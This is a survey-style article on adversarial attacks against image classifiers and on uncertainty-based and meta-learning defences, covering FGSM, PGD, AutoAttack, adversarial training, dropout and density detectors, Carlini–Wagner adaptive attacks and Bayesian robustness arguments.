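# Uncertainty-based and meta-learning defences of image classifiers against adversarial and distribution-shift attacks

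## How image classifiers are attacked, and what uncertainty and meta-learning offer

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a deep neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. It predicts the class with the highest score. It can be very accurate on images like those in its training data. It can still fail badly when somebody has altered the image slightly to cause an error, or when the image differs from the training data in some other way, for example by showing an object whose class is not on the list.

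Researchers have proposed many defences against these failures, including two families that use ideas first developed for other purposes. Uncertainty-based defences estimate how unsure a model is and use the estimate to improve or withhold its prediction. Meta-learning defences train a model on many small learning problems so that it stays accurate on new ones or adapts quickly when conditions change.

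### The attacker's problem

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The best-known one is a photograph of a panda, which the survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still uses as its illustration. It comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Goodfellow and colleagues moved the input values of GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, up or down by 0.007, and its answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon". That shift is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, far too small for a viewer to notice.

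Write x for the image, with its d pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, y for its correct class and f for the classifier. The loss L is a number that grows as the probability of the correct class falls. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or eight brightness steps out of 255. The attacker wants the classifier to choose a wrong class, but uses the loss as the objective because it has a gradient to follow, whereas the correctness of the prediction is constant almost everywhere.

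The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only its sign, and moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a small change matters. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. For a fixed ε, the shift therefore grows with the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so with an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by nearly 1. Neural networks are not linear, but they argued that such networks are linear enough for the same explanation to apply. On MNIST, a set of handwritten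 digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Such high confidence is a problem for defences that try to detect attacks by their low confidence.

FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image all the way to the edge of the budget, which is a poor guide where the loss curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

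1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back, which means clipping any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or left the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained on CIFAR-10 using PGD with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 (on the 255 scale). Seven such steps could change a pixel by 14, so clipping is needed to keep the change within the budget. They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

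PGD, as people usually ran it, was often a weaker attack than it could have been. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures to the fixed step size and to cross-entropy, the usual loss. When a network is extremely confident, the computed gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero. Multiplying all the network's scores by a large constant can therefore stop the attack without changing any of the network's decisions.

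Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not change when the classifier's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified under attack only if all four fail on it. One CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy (the share of unattacked images it classifies correctly) of 81.30%. Its robust accuracy (the share still classified correctly under attack) was 79.67% against the cross-entropy version alone and 40.22% against all four attacks. Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage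 points for 13.

### What an attack can establish

A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any error or to produce a particular wrong class. The perturbation budget sets the attacker's capabilities by limiting how much the image can change. A white-box attacker knows the model, its parameters and how the defence works, while a black-box attacker can at most submit images and read the outputs. Carlini and colleagues treat the white-box case as the proper test because designers should assume that attackers will learn the method, a long-standing principle in cryptography. A defence's freshly drawn random numbers may still stay secret, provided the attacker knows their distribution.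 Against such a model, the attacker averages over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation.

White-box access is of little use to an attacker who runs only standard software. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by the threat model. The attacker might replace the loss, or switch to a gradient-free search if the defence only masks gradients, which makes them useless but leaves the adversarial examples in place.

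A classifier is robust on an image if no perturbation within the budget changes its answer. A single perturbation that changes the answer disproves robustness, while a failed attack shows only that one search found none. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that an attacker who stops short of the optimisation problem's true maximum obtains an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the real figure may be anywhere below it. Random testing provides even weaker evidence. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

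In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the defenders had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack is therefore a minimum test, as Croce and Hein also present it.

A fair attack must also keep to the budget and norm stated for the defence. An attack that exceeds the budget or measures it in another norm may reveal something useful about the model, but it does not refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues concede that small-norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend their use by arguing that a classifier that fails against this restricted attacker will almost certainly fail against a more realistic one.

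### Adversarial training, the defence to beat

The most durable defence puts the attack inside the training procedure. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem over the model's parameters θ:

minimise over θ the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximisation is the same problem the attacker solves. In practice, for each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels.

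Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on FGSM examples, which cut the error rate under FGSM on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger perturbation budgets, a network trained this way can overfit to FGSM and show no robustness to PGD. They trained their CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples instead, and it reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the model three years later, its accuracy fell only to 44.04%. Few defences of the period withstood later attacks so well, and Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) claim in *Attacking Bayes* that only robustness results obtained with adversarial training have held up over time.

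Training on PGD lowered clean accuracy by about eight points from the 95.2% that the same architecture reached with ordinary training. With seven attack steps per batch, it also needs roughly eight gradient computations where ordinary training needs one. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, it helps mainly against the types of attack used in training. A new defence is worthwhile if it improves on these numbers or removes one of these drawbacks.

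### Images that change without an attacker

Test images can also differ from the training data for ordinary reasons. In covariate shift, the appearance of the images changes, as it does with blur, fog or a new camera, but the classes remain the same. The distribution of images P(x) differs between training and use, while P(y|x), the relation of label to image, stays fixed. In semantic shift, an image belongs to no class in the training data, so every label the classifier can give is wrong. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines both terms this way. Class frequencies or labelling can also change, but *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) leaves out this third kind of shift because it does not alter the range of images.

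The two shifts call for different responses. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the examples of a system used at night, where the categories are familiar but performance is likely to drop, and a system that is shown a bicycle when bicycles are not among its classes. A classifier should still recognise a car at night if it can, but it should refuse to classify the bicycle. Both shifts can occur in one picture.

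*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, lists adversarial examples under covariate shift, alongside changes of domain and style. This fits the formal definition, since the perturbed panda is still a panda. A shift becomes an attack when somebody chooses the change because it makes a particular classifier fail, so robustness to attacks has to be measured differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C to test performance on common corruptions and explicitly not on worst-case perturbations. A good score on it indicates robustness to typical bad conditions, but is little evidence of robustness against an opponent who searches for the worst one.

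Attackers can also target detectors that flag unfamiliar images. They might perturb a picture of an unknown object until the detector accepts it as familiar, or perturb an ordinary picture until the detector rejects it.

### Measuring uncertainty, and declining to answer

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights, rather than the single set of weights in an ordinary network. Training starts from a prior distribution and shifts it toward weights that explain the training data. The network's prediction is an average over the resulting distribution. Exact calculation is infeasible for neural networks, so practitioners approximate the distribution and average the predictions of a sample of networks drawn from it.

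The sample makes it possible to ask where doubt comes from. The usual tool is entropy, H, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally probable. Feng and colleagues give the standard split:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each network's prediction) + I(Y; Θ)

The left side is total uncertainty. The average on the right is data uncertainty, the doubt present within each individual network, which should reflect noise in the data. The last term, the mutual information between the label Y and the weights Θ, is model uncertainty, and it measures how far the sampled networks disagree. With two classes, two networks and entropy in nats (natural-logarithm units), the quantities look like this:

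| Predictions of the two networks | Total | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the top row the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), whose entropy is ln 2, or 0.693. Each network's own prediction has entropy −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325, and the remaining 0.368 is disagreement between the networks. The middle row has the same total entropy but no disagreement, because both networks give each class a probability of 0.5, as they might for a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. An attacker would like to reach the bottom row with the wrong class ranked first, because every measure of uncertainty is low there.

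Selective prediction uses such a number to decide whether to answer. The system answers when uncertainty is at or below a threshold τ and otherwise rejects the input, perhaps passing it to a person. If it uses total uncertainty and τ = 0.5, it rejects the top two rows and answers the third. A lower threshold avoids more errors but rejects more good images, and a system that rejects everything makes no errors. Feng and colleagues therefore judge accuracy over a range of thresholds, while Carlini and colleagues want anyone proposing a defence that rejects inputs to report how much the rejections reduce performance on clean images.

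With the gate in place, an attacker who wants to get a wrong answer through must both cause the error and keep uncertainty below τ, within the same budget. An attacker who wants to make the system useless only needs to raise the uncertainty of ordinary images above τ.

### Learning to learn: the two loops of MAML

Meta-learning treats whole learning problems as training examples. Much of the robustness work builds on model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. MAML trains initial parameters θ so that one or a few gradient steps on a handful of images produce a good classifier for a new task. A typical task is to distinguish five classes given one or five labelled examples of each.

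Every task supplies two groups of labelled images. The model adapts on the support set, and the query set serves to test the adapted model. In the inner loop, the learner begins at θ and takes a gradient step on the support set of task i:

θ′ᵢ = θ − α ∇ L_support,i(θ)

The outer loop then measures the loss of each adapted model on its query set and changes the common starting point, with a step size β:

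θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ L_query,i(θ′ᵢ)

Here the gradient is taken with respect to θ, not θ′ᵢ, so it has to pass back through the inner step. This requires second derivatives and an additional backward pass. A first-order version omits both and needs less computation.

A one-parameter example shows the benefit of this. Suppose task A has the loss ½θ² and task B has the loss ½ · 9(θ − 1)², with α = 0.1 and the same loss for support and query. Ordinary training on the sum of the two losses converges to θ = 0.9, close to B's optimum, because B's loss is steeper. But from any starting point, one inner step covers nine tenths of the distance to B's optimum and only one tenth of the distance to A's. The best starting point for MAML is therefore θ = 0.1, close to the optimum of A, the task that adapts more slowly.

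After training, Finn and colleagues measure performance on held-out tasks. Their procedure does not include an attacker, so anyone who wants robustness has to add one, for example by perturbing the query images or by treating each type of attack as a separate task.

### Why both families looked promising

Researchers hoped that model uncertainty would reveal adversarial examples, on the assumption that these lie away from the region that real images occupy. If so, the training data barely constrain how a network behaves there, and networks that fit the data equally well should disagree. Model uncertainty would then rise, and a gate that rejects uncertain inputs would block the attack. Averaging the networks' predictions might help even without a gate, since one perturbation would have to fool many networks. Feng and colleagues, who set out to test such claims, acknowledge that there were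 good reasons to suspect an advantage in principle.

However, Goodfellow and colleagues had already reported in 2014 that the same adversarial example often fools networks with different architectures and different training subsets, and that averaging models did not significantly reduce vulnerability. If the sampled networks share their mistakes, they fall in the bottom row of the table. The case for uncertainty therefore depends on whether the networks still disagree when an attacker is trying to make them agree.

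Meta-learning was appealing because adversarial training needs a large training set and has to be repeated in full for new classes. A model that had practised on many small tasks under attack might instead learn new classes robustly from a few images. Similarly, a model that had practised on many types of attack might adjust to a type it had never seen. Both possibilities depend on MAML's assumption that new tasks come from the same distribution as the practice tasks, but an attacker can choose an attack from outside that distribution. Adapting to a new attack also requires examples of it, and MAML's inner loop needs correct labels for them. The attacked images that reach a classifier in use don't come with labels.

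## 2017: Dropout uncertainty as a detector, and the first attack that evaded it

Dropout can show, with little computation, whether sampled networks disagree about an adversarial image. It switches off randomly chosen hidden units during training to reduce overfitting, and practitioners normally turn it off before using the network. If they leave it on, each run drops a different random selection of units, so the prediction for the same image varies slightly. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani had argued that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference, so the resulting networks can be treated as samples from a distribution over weights. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) used them to build a detector in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*.

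### The dropout score and the density score

An adversarial image that lies off the region of natural images may be far from or close to the training images of the class the network mistakes it for. Feinman and colleagues expected a measure of distance to detect the far ones, and hoped that model uncertainty would help with the close ones, for which distance is of little use.

To measure uncertainty, they ran each image through the network T = 50 times with dropout on. If pᵢ is the list of class probabilities from run i, the score is the mean squared norm of the outputs minus the squared norm of their mean:

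U(x) = (1/T) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ‖² − ‖(1/T) Σᵢ pᵢ‖²

Suppose two runs return (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has a squared norm of 1, and their mean, (0.5, 0.5), has a squared norm of 0.5, so U = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Two identical outputs give U = 0, even if both are (0.5, 0.5). Like the mutual information, U measures only disagreement between runs, not uncertainty that all the runs share. These networks applied dropout only after the last pooling layer, so all 50 runs used the same convolutional layers and differed only near the output.

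The second score is a kernel density estimate. Let φ(x) be the activations of the last hidden layer and t the class that the network predicts. Up to a constant factor, the density is

K(x) = average, over training images s of class t, of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²)

It is high when the image's features lie close to those of many training images of the predicted class. The bandwidth σ sets how close they must be to count.

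### How well the scores detected attacks

Feinman and colleagues tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. Their networks' accuracies on clean images were 98.7%, 82.6% and 92.2%. The attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM, which resembles PGD without the random start), JSMA (which changes a few pixels by a large amount), and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that also limits the number of changed pixels. They ran BIM in two ways, stopping at the first wrong prediction or continuing well beyond it. For every adversarial image, they also made one with random noise of the same size as the attack's changes, which the detector was supposed to let through.

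A logistic regression combined the two scores. The table below reports its area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal or noisy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The middle columns show the share of CIFAR-10 images whose score moved in the expected direction after the attack.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Uncertainty rose | Density fell | AUC, both scores |
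|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.7% | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| BIM, stopped at first error | 83.4% | 76.4% | 81.1% |
| BIM, continued | 4.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| JSMA | 93.5% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner, few pixels | 92.9% | 92.4% | 92.2% |

Over all attacks, the AUC was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN. Computing the scores requires no adversarial examples, but the regression that weights them was trained on examples of the same attacks it was tested on.

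The continued BIM attack was an early sign that uncertainty could fail as a detector. BIM only raises the loss and does not try to control uncertainty. Yet nearly all the images it pushed far into the wrong class had lower uncertainty than their originals, because the thinned networks made the same wrong prediction. The detector still did well, presumably because of the density score. Feinman and colleagues called both scores "reliable indicators", but they tested no attack designed to fool either one.

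In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) studied four kinds of Bayesian neural network, including one based on dropout. They measured total uncertainty, model uncertainty and the variation ratio, which is the share of sampled networks whose prediction differs from the most common one. On MNIST, they found that all three rose as the attack grew stronger, and concluded that these measures could support an effective detector.

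Their evidence is weaker than Feinman's. They tested only FGSM, aimed at the average prediction of 100 sampled networks, and did not try to keep uncertainty low. They reported no detection or false-alarm rates and left stronger attacks to future work. Uncertainty also rose in much the same way under random noise. They took this as a sign that the networks treat adversarial images as lying far from the training data, but it also means that an uncertainty threshold would reject many harmless noisy images. One of the four networks was highly confident about some images of purely random pixels, which fits poorly with the idea that uncertainty measures distance from the training data.

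### Carlini and Wagner attack the dropout score

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, counting Feinman's two scores as separate detectors. The others included additional neural networks trained to recognise attacks, methods based on principal component analysis, and a simple blur. They considered three attackers: one who was unaware of the detector, one who knew it completely, and one who knew the method but had to train a copy on different data.

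All three used the Carlini–Wagner attack in its Euclidean (L2) form. The attacker picks a target class t and solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

Z holds the raw class scores that the network converts to probabilities. The loss ℓ falls as the target class's score rises relative to the highest other score, and stops falling once it exceeds that score by κ. A binary search sets c, the weight of this loss relative to the size of the perturbation. The attack has no fixed maximum perturbation size, so Carlini and Wagner measured robustness by the average length of the perturbation needed, which they call the distortion.

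They ran the dropout detector 30 times per image and flagged the image if U exceeded 0.02. This threshold is strict. In a two-class problem, two runs that give the first class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 are enough to reach it. If 29 of 30 runs return (1, 0) and one returns (0, 1), the score is 0.064, more than three times the threshold.

The detector initially performed well. On MNIST, it caught 96% of the adversarial images made with FGSM and JSMA and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary images. It caught 75% of the Carlini–Wagner attack's images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attack was run without knowledge of the detector.

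For their first adaptive attack, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as an additional class, with the score

(1 + U(x) − τ) · maxᵢ Z(x)ᵢ

When U is above the threshold τ, this class outscores all the others. An attacker who gets the target class to win has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector. A similar construction had succeeded every time against a detector that used a second neural network, but when the attack was tried on the dropout detector, it still caught 60% of the adversarial images.

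Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their own objective. U depends on the network's probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, while the raw scores vary much less. No single value of c could balance the terms, so gradient descent rarely found a solution. If they had stopped there, the 60% would have looked like robustness to an adaptive attack.

Their second attempt left U out of the objective altogether. They sampled K thinned networks, kept the random choices in each one fixed, and minimised the sum of the losses:

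ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ ℓ_Zⱼ(x′), for j = 1 to K

If all K networks classify an image as the target class, other thinned networks very probably will too. Their outputs then agree, so U falls below the threshold even though the attacker never computed U. This attack succeeded 98% of the time and is an early case of expectation over transformation.

### What dropout cost the attacker

Dropout did force the attack to make larger changes to the images. On MNIST the mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people start to notice the change. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained imperceptible. For comparison, with pixel values between 0 and 1, moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.74. An attack of length 1.1 may still change some pixels by more than 8/255, because L2 length measures the total change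 to the image rather than the largest change to any pixel.

Most of the other detectors raised the distortion far less. Two that were trained on examples of adversarial images raised it by roughly 10% on MNIST and under 5% on CIFAR-10. A detector that used the network's inner layers raised it by 34% on CIFAR-10, and blurring the image did not raise it at all.

Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten detectors that was "not completely broken", based on how attacks transfer between networks. They trained two networks on different parts of the MNIST training data. Adversarial images built to defeat the first network's dropout detector also fooled the second 90% of the time. Raising the distortion by 15%, to 4.23, increased this to 98%. Knowing the defended network's weights therefore gave the attacker little advantage. The white-box attacker had to find a perturbation that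 worked on nearly every thinned network, which is much like fooling an unseen network.

The same reasoning explains the large increase on CIFAR-10, where adversarial images that transfer need about four times as much distortion as those that don't. Dropout can force an attacker to find perturbations that transfer, but on CIFAR-10 such perturbations exist and are still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless considered randomisation the most promising direction for further work, especially if someone could stop attacks from transferring.

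### Why the density score failed on CIFAR-10

On MNIST, the density score resisted attack slightly better than dropout. It detected the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack, and an attacker who knew about the score needed a mean distortion of 3.81 to evade it, enough for people to begin to notice. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for any density below the median of the training images. They first found an ordinary adversarial image and then adjusted it until the penalty disappeared. A random sample of 100 training images was enough to estimate the density. An attacker who had only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, succeeded with the same distortion.

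On CIFAR-10, no adaptive attack was necessary, because for 80% of the test images the nearest adversarial image had a higher density than the original. A detector that flags low densities would reject many of the originals before it rejected their adversarial versions.

The way the score is calculated may explain this. It measures how close an image is to the training images of its predicted class, using the features from which the network makes its prediction. To make the network predict "truck", an attacker has to change those features until they resemble a truck's, which can also raise the density for trucks. Feinman and colleagues had seen part of this on MNIST, where the density for the wrong class rose as BIM proceeded. They expected the image to move toward the wrong class's region without entering it. On CIFAR-10, the attack evidently brought most images close enough to score as more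 typical than the originals.

This seems to contradict Feinman's result that the density fell for 92.4% of CIFAR-10 images under a Carlini–Wagner attack. But Feinman used a version of the attack that changes a few pixels a lot, on a network that was 82.6% accurate, and its changes had a mean Euclidean length of 2.70. Carlini and Wagner used the version that minimises Euclidean length, on a 91.5% accurate network that could be fooled without the defence by a change of only about 0.2. The density score probably detects large perturbations and misses small ones.

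The dataset may also partly explain the better result on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner point out that the density score is effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier built on the network's features, and that related kernel methods were already known to help on MNIST. One of the other ten detectors worked on MNIST because the digits' border pixels are nearly always zero and the attacks made them slightly positive, but it found no difference on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner therefore advised against testing a detector only on MNIST, or only against FGSM and JSMA, but Rawat's study had used only MNIST and FGSM.

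### Later detectors built on the same signals

Carlini and Wagner attacked the two scores separately and did not test the logistic regression that combined them. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues later tested the combined detector against 17 to 19 white-box attacks per dataset in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021). The attackers knew the classifier but not the detector, and the regression was trained on each attack before being tested on it. Even so, the detector caught on average 53% of successful attacks on MNIST, 46% on CIFAR-10, 49% on SVHN and 31% on the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet. It wrongly flagged 2% to 9% of clean images.

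The detection rate depended heavily on the attack, so a user could not know how well the detector would work without knowing the attack in advance. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught 99.9% of PGD examples with a budget of 16/255, but only 0.1% of FGSM examples with a budget of 32/255. When the attacker computed the same PGD attack on a substitute network, the detection rate fell to 0.3%.

Other researchers used different measurements for the same two ideas. Some, including Smith and Gal, replaced the dropout variance with mutual information. Others replaced the density with local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how an image's distances to its nearest neighbours are distributed. The review by Aldahdooh and colleagues lists local intrinsic dimensionality among the methods that later attacks circumvented.

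*Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) introduced SFAD, a more elaborate successor trained without adversarial examples. It replaces dropout variance with a rejection score that the detector learns along with its classification task. It replaces the density in one layer with three small classifiers, each taking one of the network's last three layers as input, and a fourth that combines their outputs. SFAD flags an image if any rejection score is too low, if the fourth classifier is not confident enough, or if that classifier predicts a different class from the original network. Aldahdooh et al. set the thresholds to reject at most 10% of clean images.

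On CIFAR-10, either SFAD flagged the image or the network classified it correctly in 90.7% of cases under FGSM and 65.2% under PGD, averaged over several budgets, and in 56.0% under a high-confidence version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. None of these attackers knew about the detector. SFAD's designers assumed that its several parts would make it hard to attack even for someone who did know, but left that test for later. The dropout result is a reason to doubt this assumption, because the attack that evaded dropout also had to fool many networks at once, and did so by summing their losses. In the review's tests, also with attackers unaware of the detector, SFAD caught 52% of white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and 35% on Tiny-ImageNet, with false alarms on 11% and 16% of clean images.

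## 2018–2022: The argument that Bayesian networks resist attack

Dropout only crudely approximates a full Bayesian neural network. The networks it samples all share one set of trained weights, so they may disagree less than networks drawn from the posterior, the distribution over weights after training. Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout therefore left open whether a network with a better approximation of the posterior would resist. Two theoretical arguments suggested that it would. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, argued that an ideal Bayesian classifier is correct near its training data and unsure everywhere else. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that averaging over the posterior removes the gradient an attacker would follow.

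### Gal and Smith's two conditions

Gal and Smith define adversarial examples in terms of confidence. For a two-class classifier that gives class 1 probability p, a prediction is confident if p is above 0.9 or below 0.1. An input is adversarial if it is far from the training data but still gets a confident prediction, or if a small perturbation changes a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of the other. A wrong answer with p = 0.6 does not count, so the theorem is about a classifier that may decline to answer.

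The first condition is invariance, which means the model must give the same answer under every transformation that leaves the label unchanged, such as shifting a digit by one pixel. Each training image then represents all its transformed versions. "Idealised" also means that every network in the posterior assigns all these images their correct labels with probability exactly 1, which is possible only if no image has both labels.

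The second condition concerns uncertainty. Because predictions change continuously with the input, each training image has a ball around it, of some radius δ, in which the prediction stays confident and correct. Outside all these balls, model uncertainty must exceed the entropy of the prediction (0.9, 0.1), which is 0.325 nats. The proof then has two cases:

1. If an input lies inside a ball, the prediction is confident and agrees with the label of the training image at the centre.
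2. If it lies outside every ball, model uncertainty is above 0.325. Total uncertainty is never smaller than model uncertainty, so the entropy of the average prediction is also above 0.325. This forces p to lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and the prediction is not confident.

Without invariance the result would be trivial, since a model that rejects everything except its training images also has no adversarial examples. Gal and Smith illustrate this with the dataset from *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), two concentric high-dimensional spheres, one for each class. Neural networks can classify a huge validation set perfectly and still have adversarial examples on the spheres. A network with built-in rotation invariance needs only one training point per sphere to classify every other point on the spheres correctly, but it may be confident about points far from both. A Bayesian network without the invariance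 would be safe, but it would reject most of each sphere. An idealised Bayesian network with the invariance would classify the two spheres and reject everything else.

The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it requires low confidence wherever the first case does not guarantee a correct answer. Gal and Smith acknowledge that theirs is "not an 'existence' proof" and that some Bayesian networks will not meet the condition. The theorem also sets no minimum for δ. If the balls are smaller than the perturbation budget, an attacker can push ordinary images out of them and make the classifier reject those images. In practice, nobody can list all the transformations that preserve the label of a natural photograph, as the invariance condition requires. Carbone and colleagues objected that it is unclear how to check this condition.

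### How close real posteriors come

Gal and Smith approximated the ideal with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that gets closer to the true posterior the longer it runs but is too slow for large networks. They generated 5,000 synthetic images of the digits 0, 1 and 4 from a model that let them calculate how probable any image was. Images became less probable as an attack on an ordinary network altered them, and the HMC network's model uncertainty was higher for less probable images. Both findings fit the assumptions that adversarial examples lie away from real images and that model uncertainty can reveal when an image does.

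They then attacked the networks with the momentum iterative method (MIM), a multi-step gradient attack that had won a 2017 competition. The table gives the share of images whose label changed.

| Largest change per pixel | Network | Changed by MIM | Changed by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | HMC | 14% | 10% |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | HMC | 32% | 23% |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 97% | 3% |

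MIM did little better than noise against the HMC network. But noise of size 0.2 changed 23% of the HMC network's answers and only 3% of the ordinary network's, so the HMC network was much less stable under unoptimised changes. The attack also sampled only one new network for each gradient, which gives a noisy estimate of the average gradient the attacker needs.

When Gal and Smith replaced HMC with dropout, they found "holes", regions far from any digit where the dropout network was confident and the HMC network was not. They searched for these holes without using gradients and turned them into meaningless images. The search produced a prediction with probability above 0.9 in 76% of attempts, though they generated only 15 images. Combining four separately trained dropout networks covered some of the holes and lowered the MIM attack's success rate from 37% to 26% with a budget of 0.1. With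 a budget of 0.175, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time, down from 91%.

Smith and Gal (2018) also tested dropout on photographs of cats and dogs, in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. They took a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, already trained on ImageNet, and replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer. They ran each image through the network 20 times. The detector had to separate attacked images from a mixture of clean and noisy ones. These results are for the smaller of their two budgets, ε = 5. "Dropout off" means the same weights without dropout at test time.

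| Attack | Success, dropout off | Success, dropout on | AUC, total uncertainty | AUC, model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 75.7% | 90.0% | 7.1% | 72.8% |
| FGSM | 51.7% | 56.3% | 42.6% | 55.7% |
| MIM | 74.3% | 91.7% | 4.8% | 65.7% |

An AUC of 7.1% means that attacked images nearly always had lower total uncertainty than normal ones. Smith and Gal suggest that this is because many ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the model. Model uncertainty excludes this ambiguity. It was the only measure that detected attacks better than guessing, although none of the attacks was designed to keep it low.

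Smith and Gal's analysis implies that an attacker could keep model uncertainty, measured by mutual information, low by making the average prediction confidently wrong, since model uncertainty can never exceed total uncertainty. The dropout variance that Feinman and colleagues used has the same weakness, because it is the first term in a series expansion of the mutual information. For two networks that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the variance score is 0.32 and the mutual information is 0.368.

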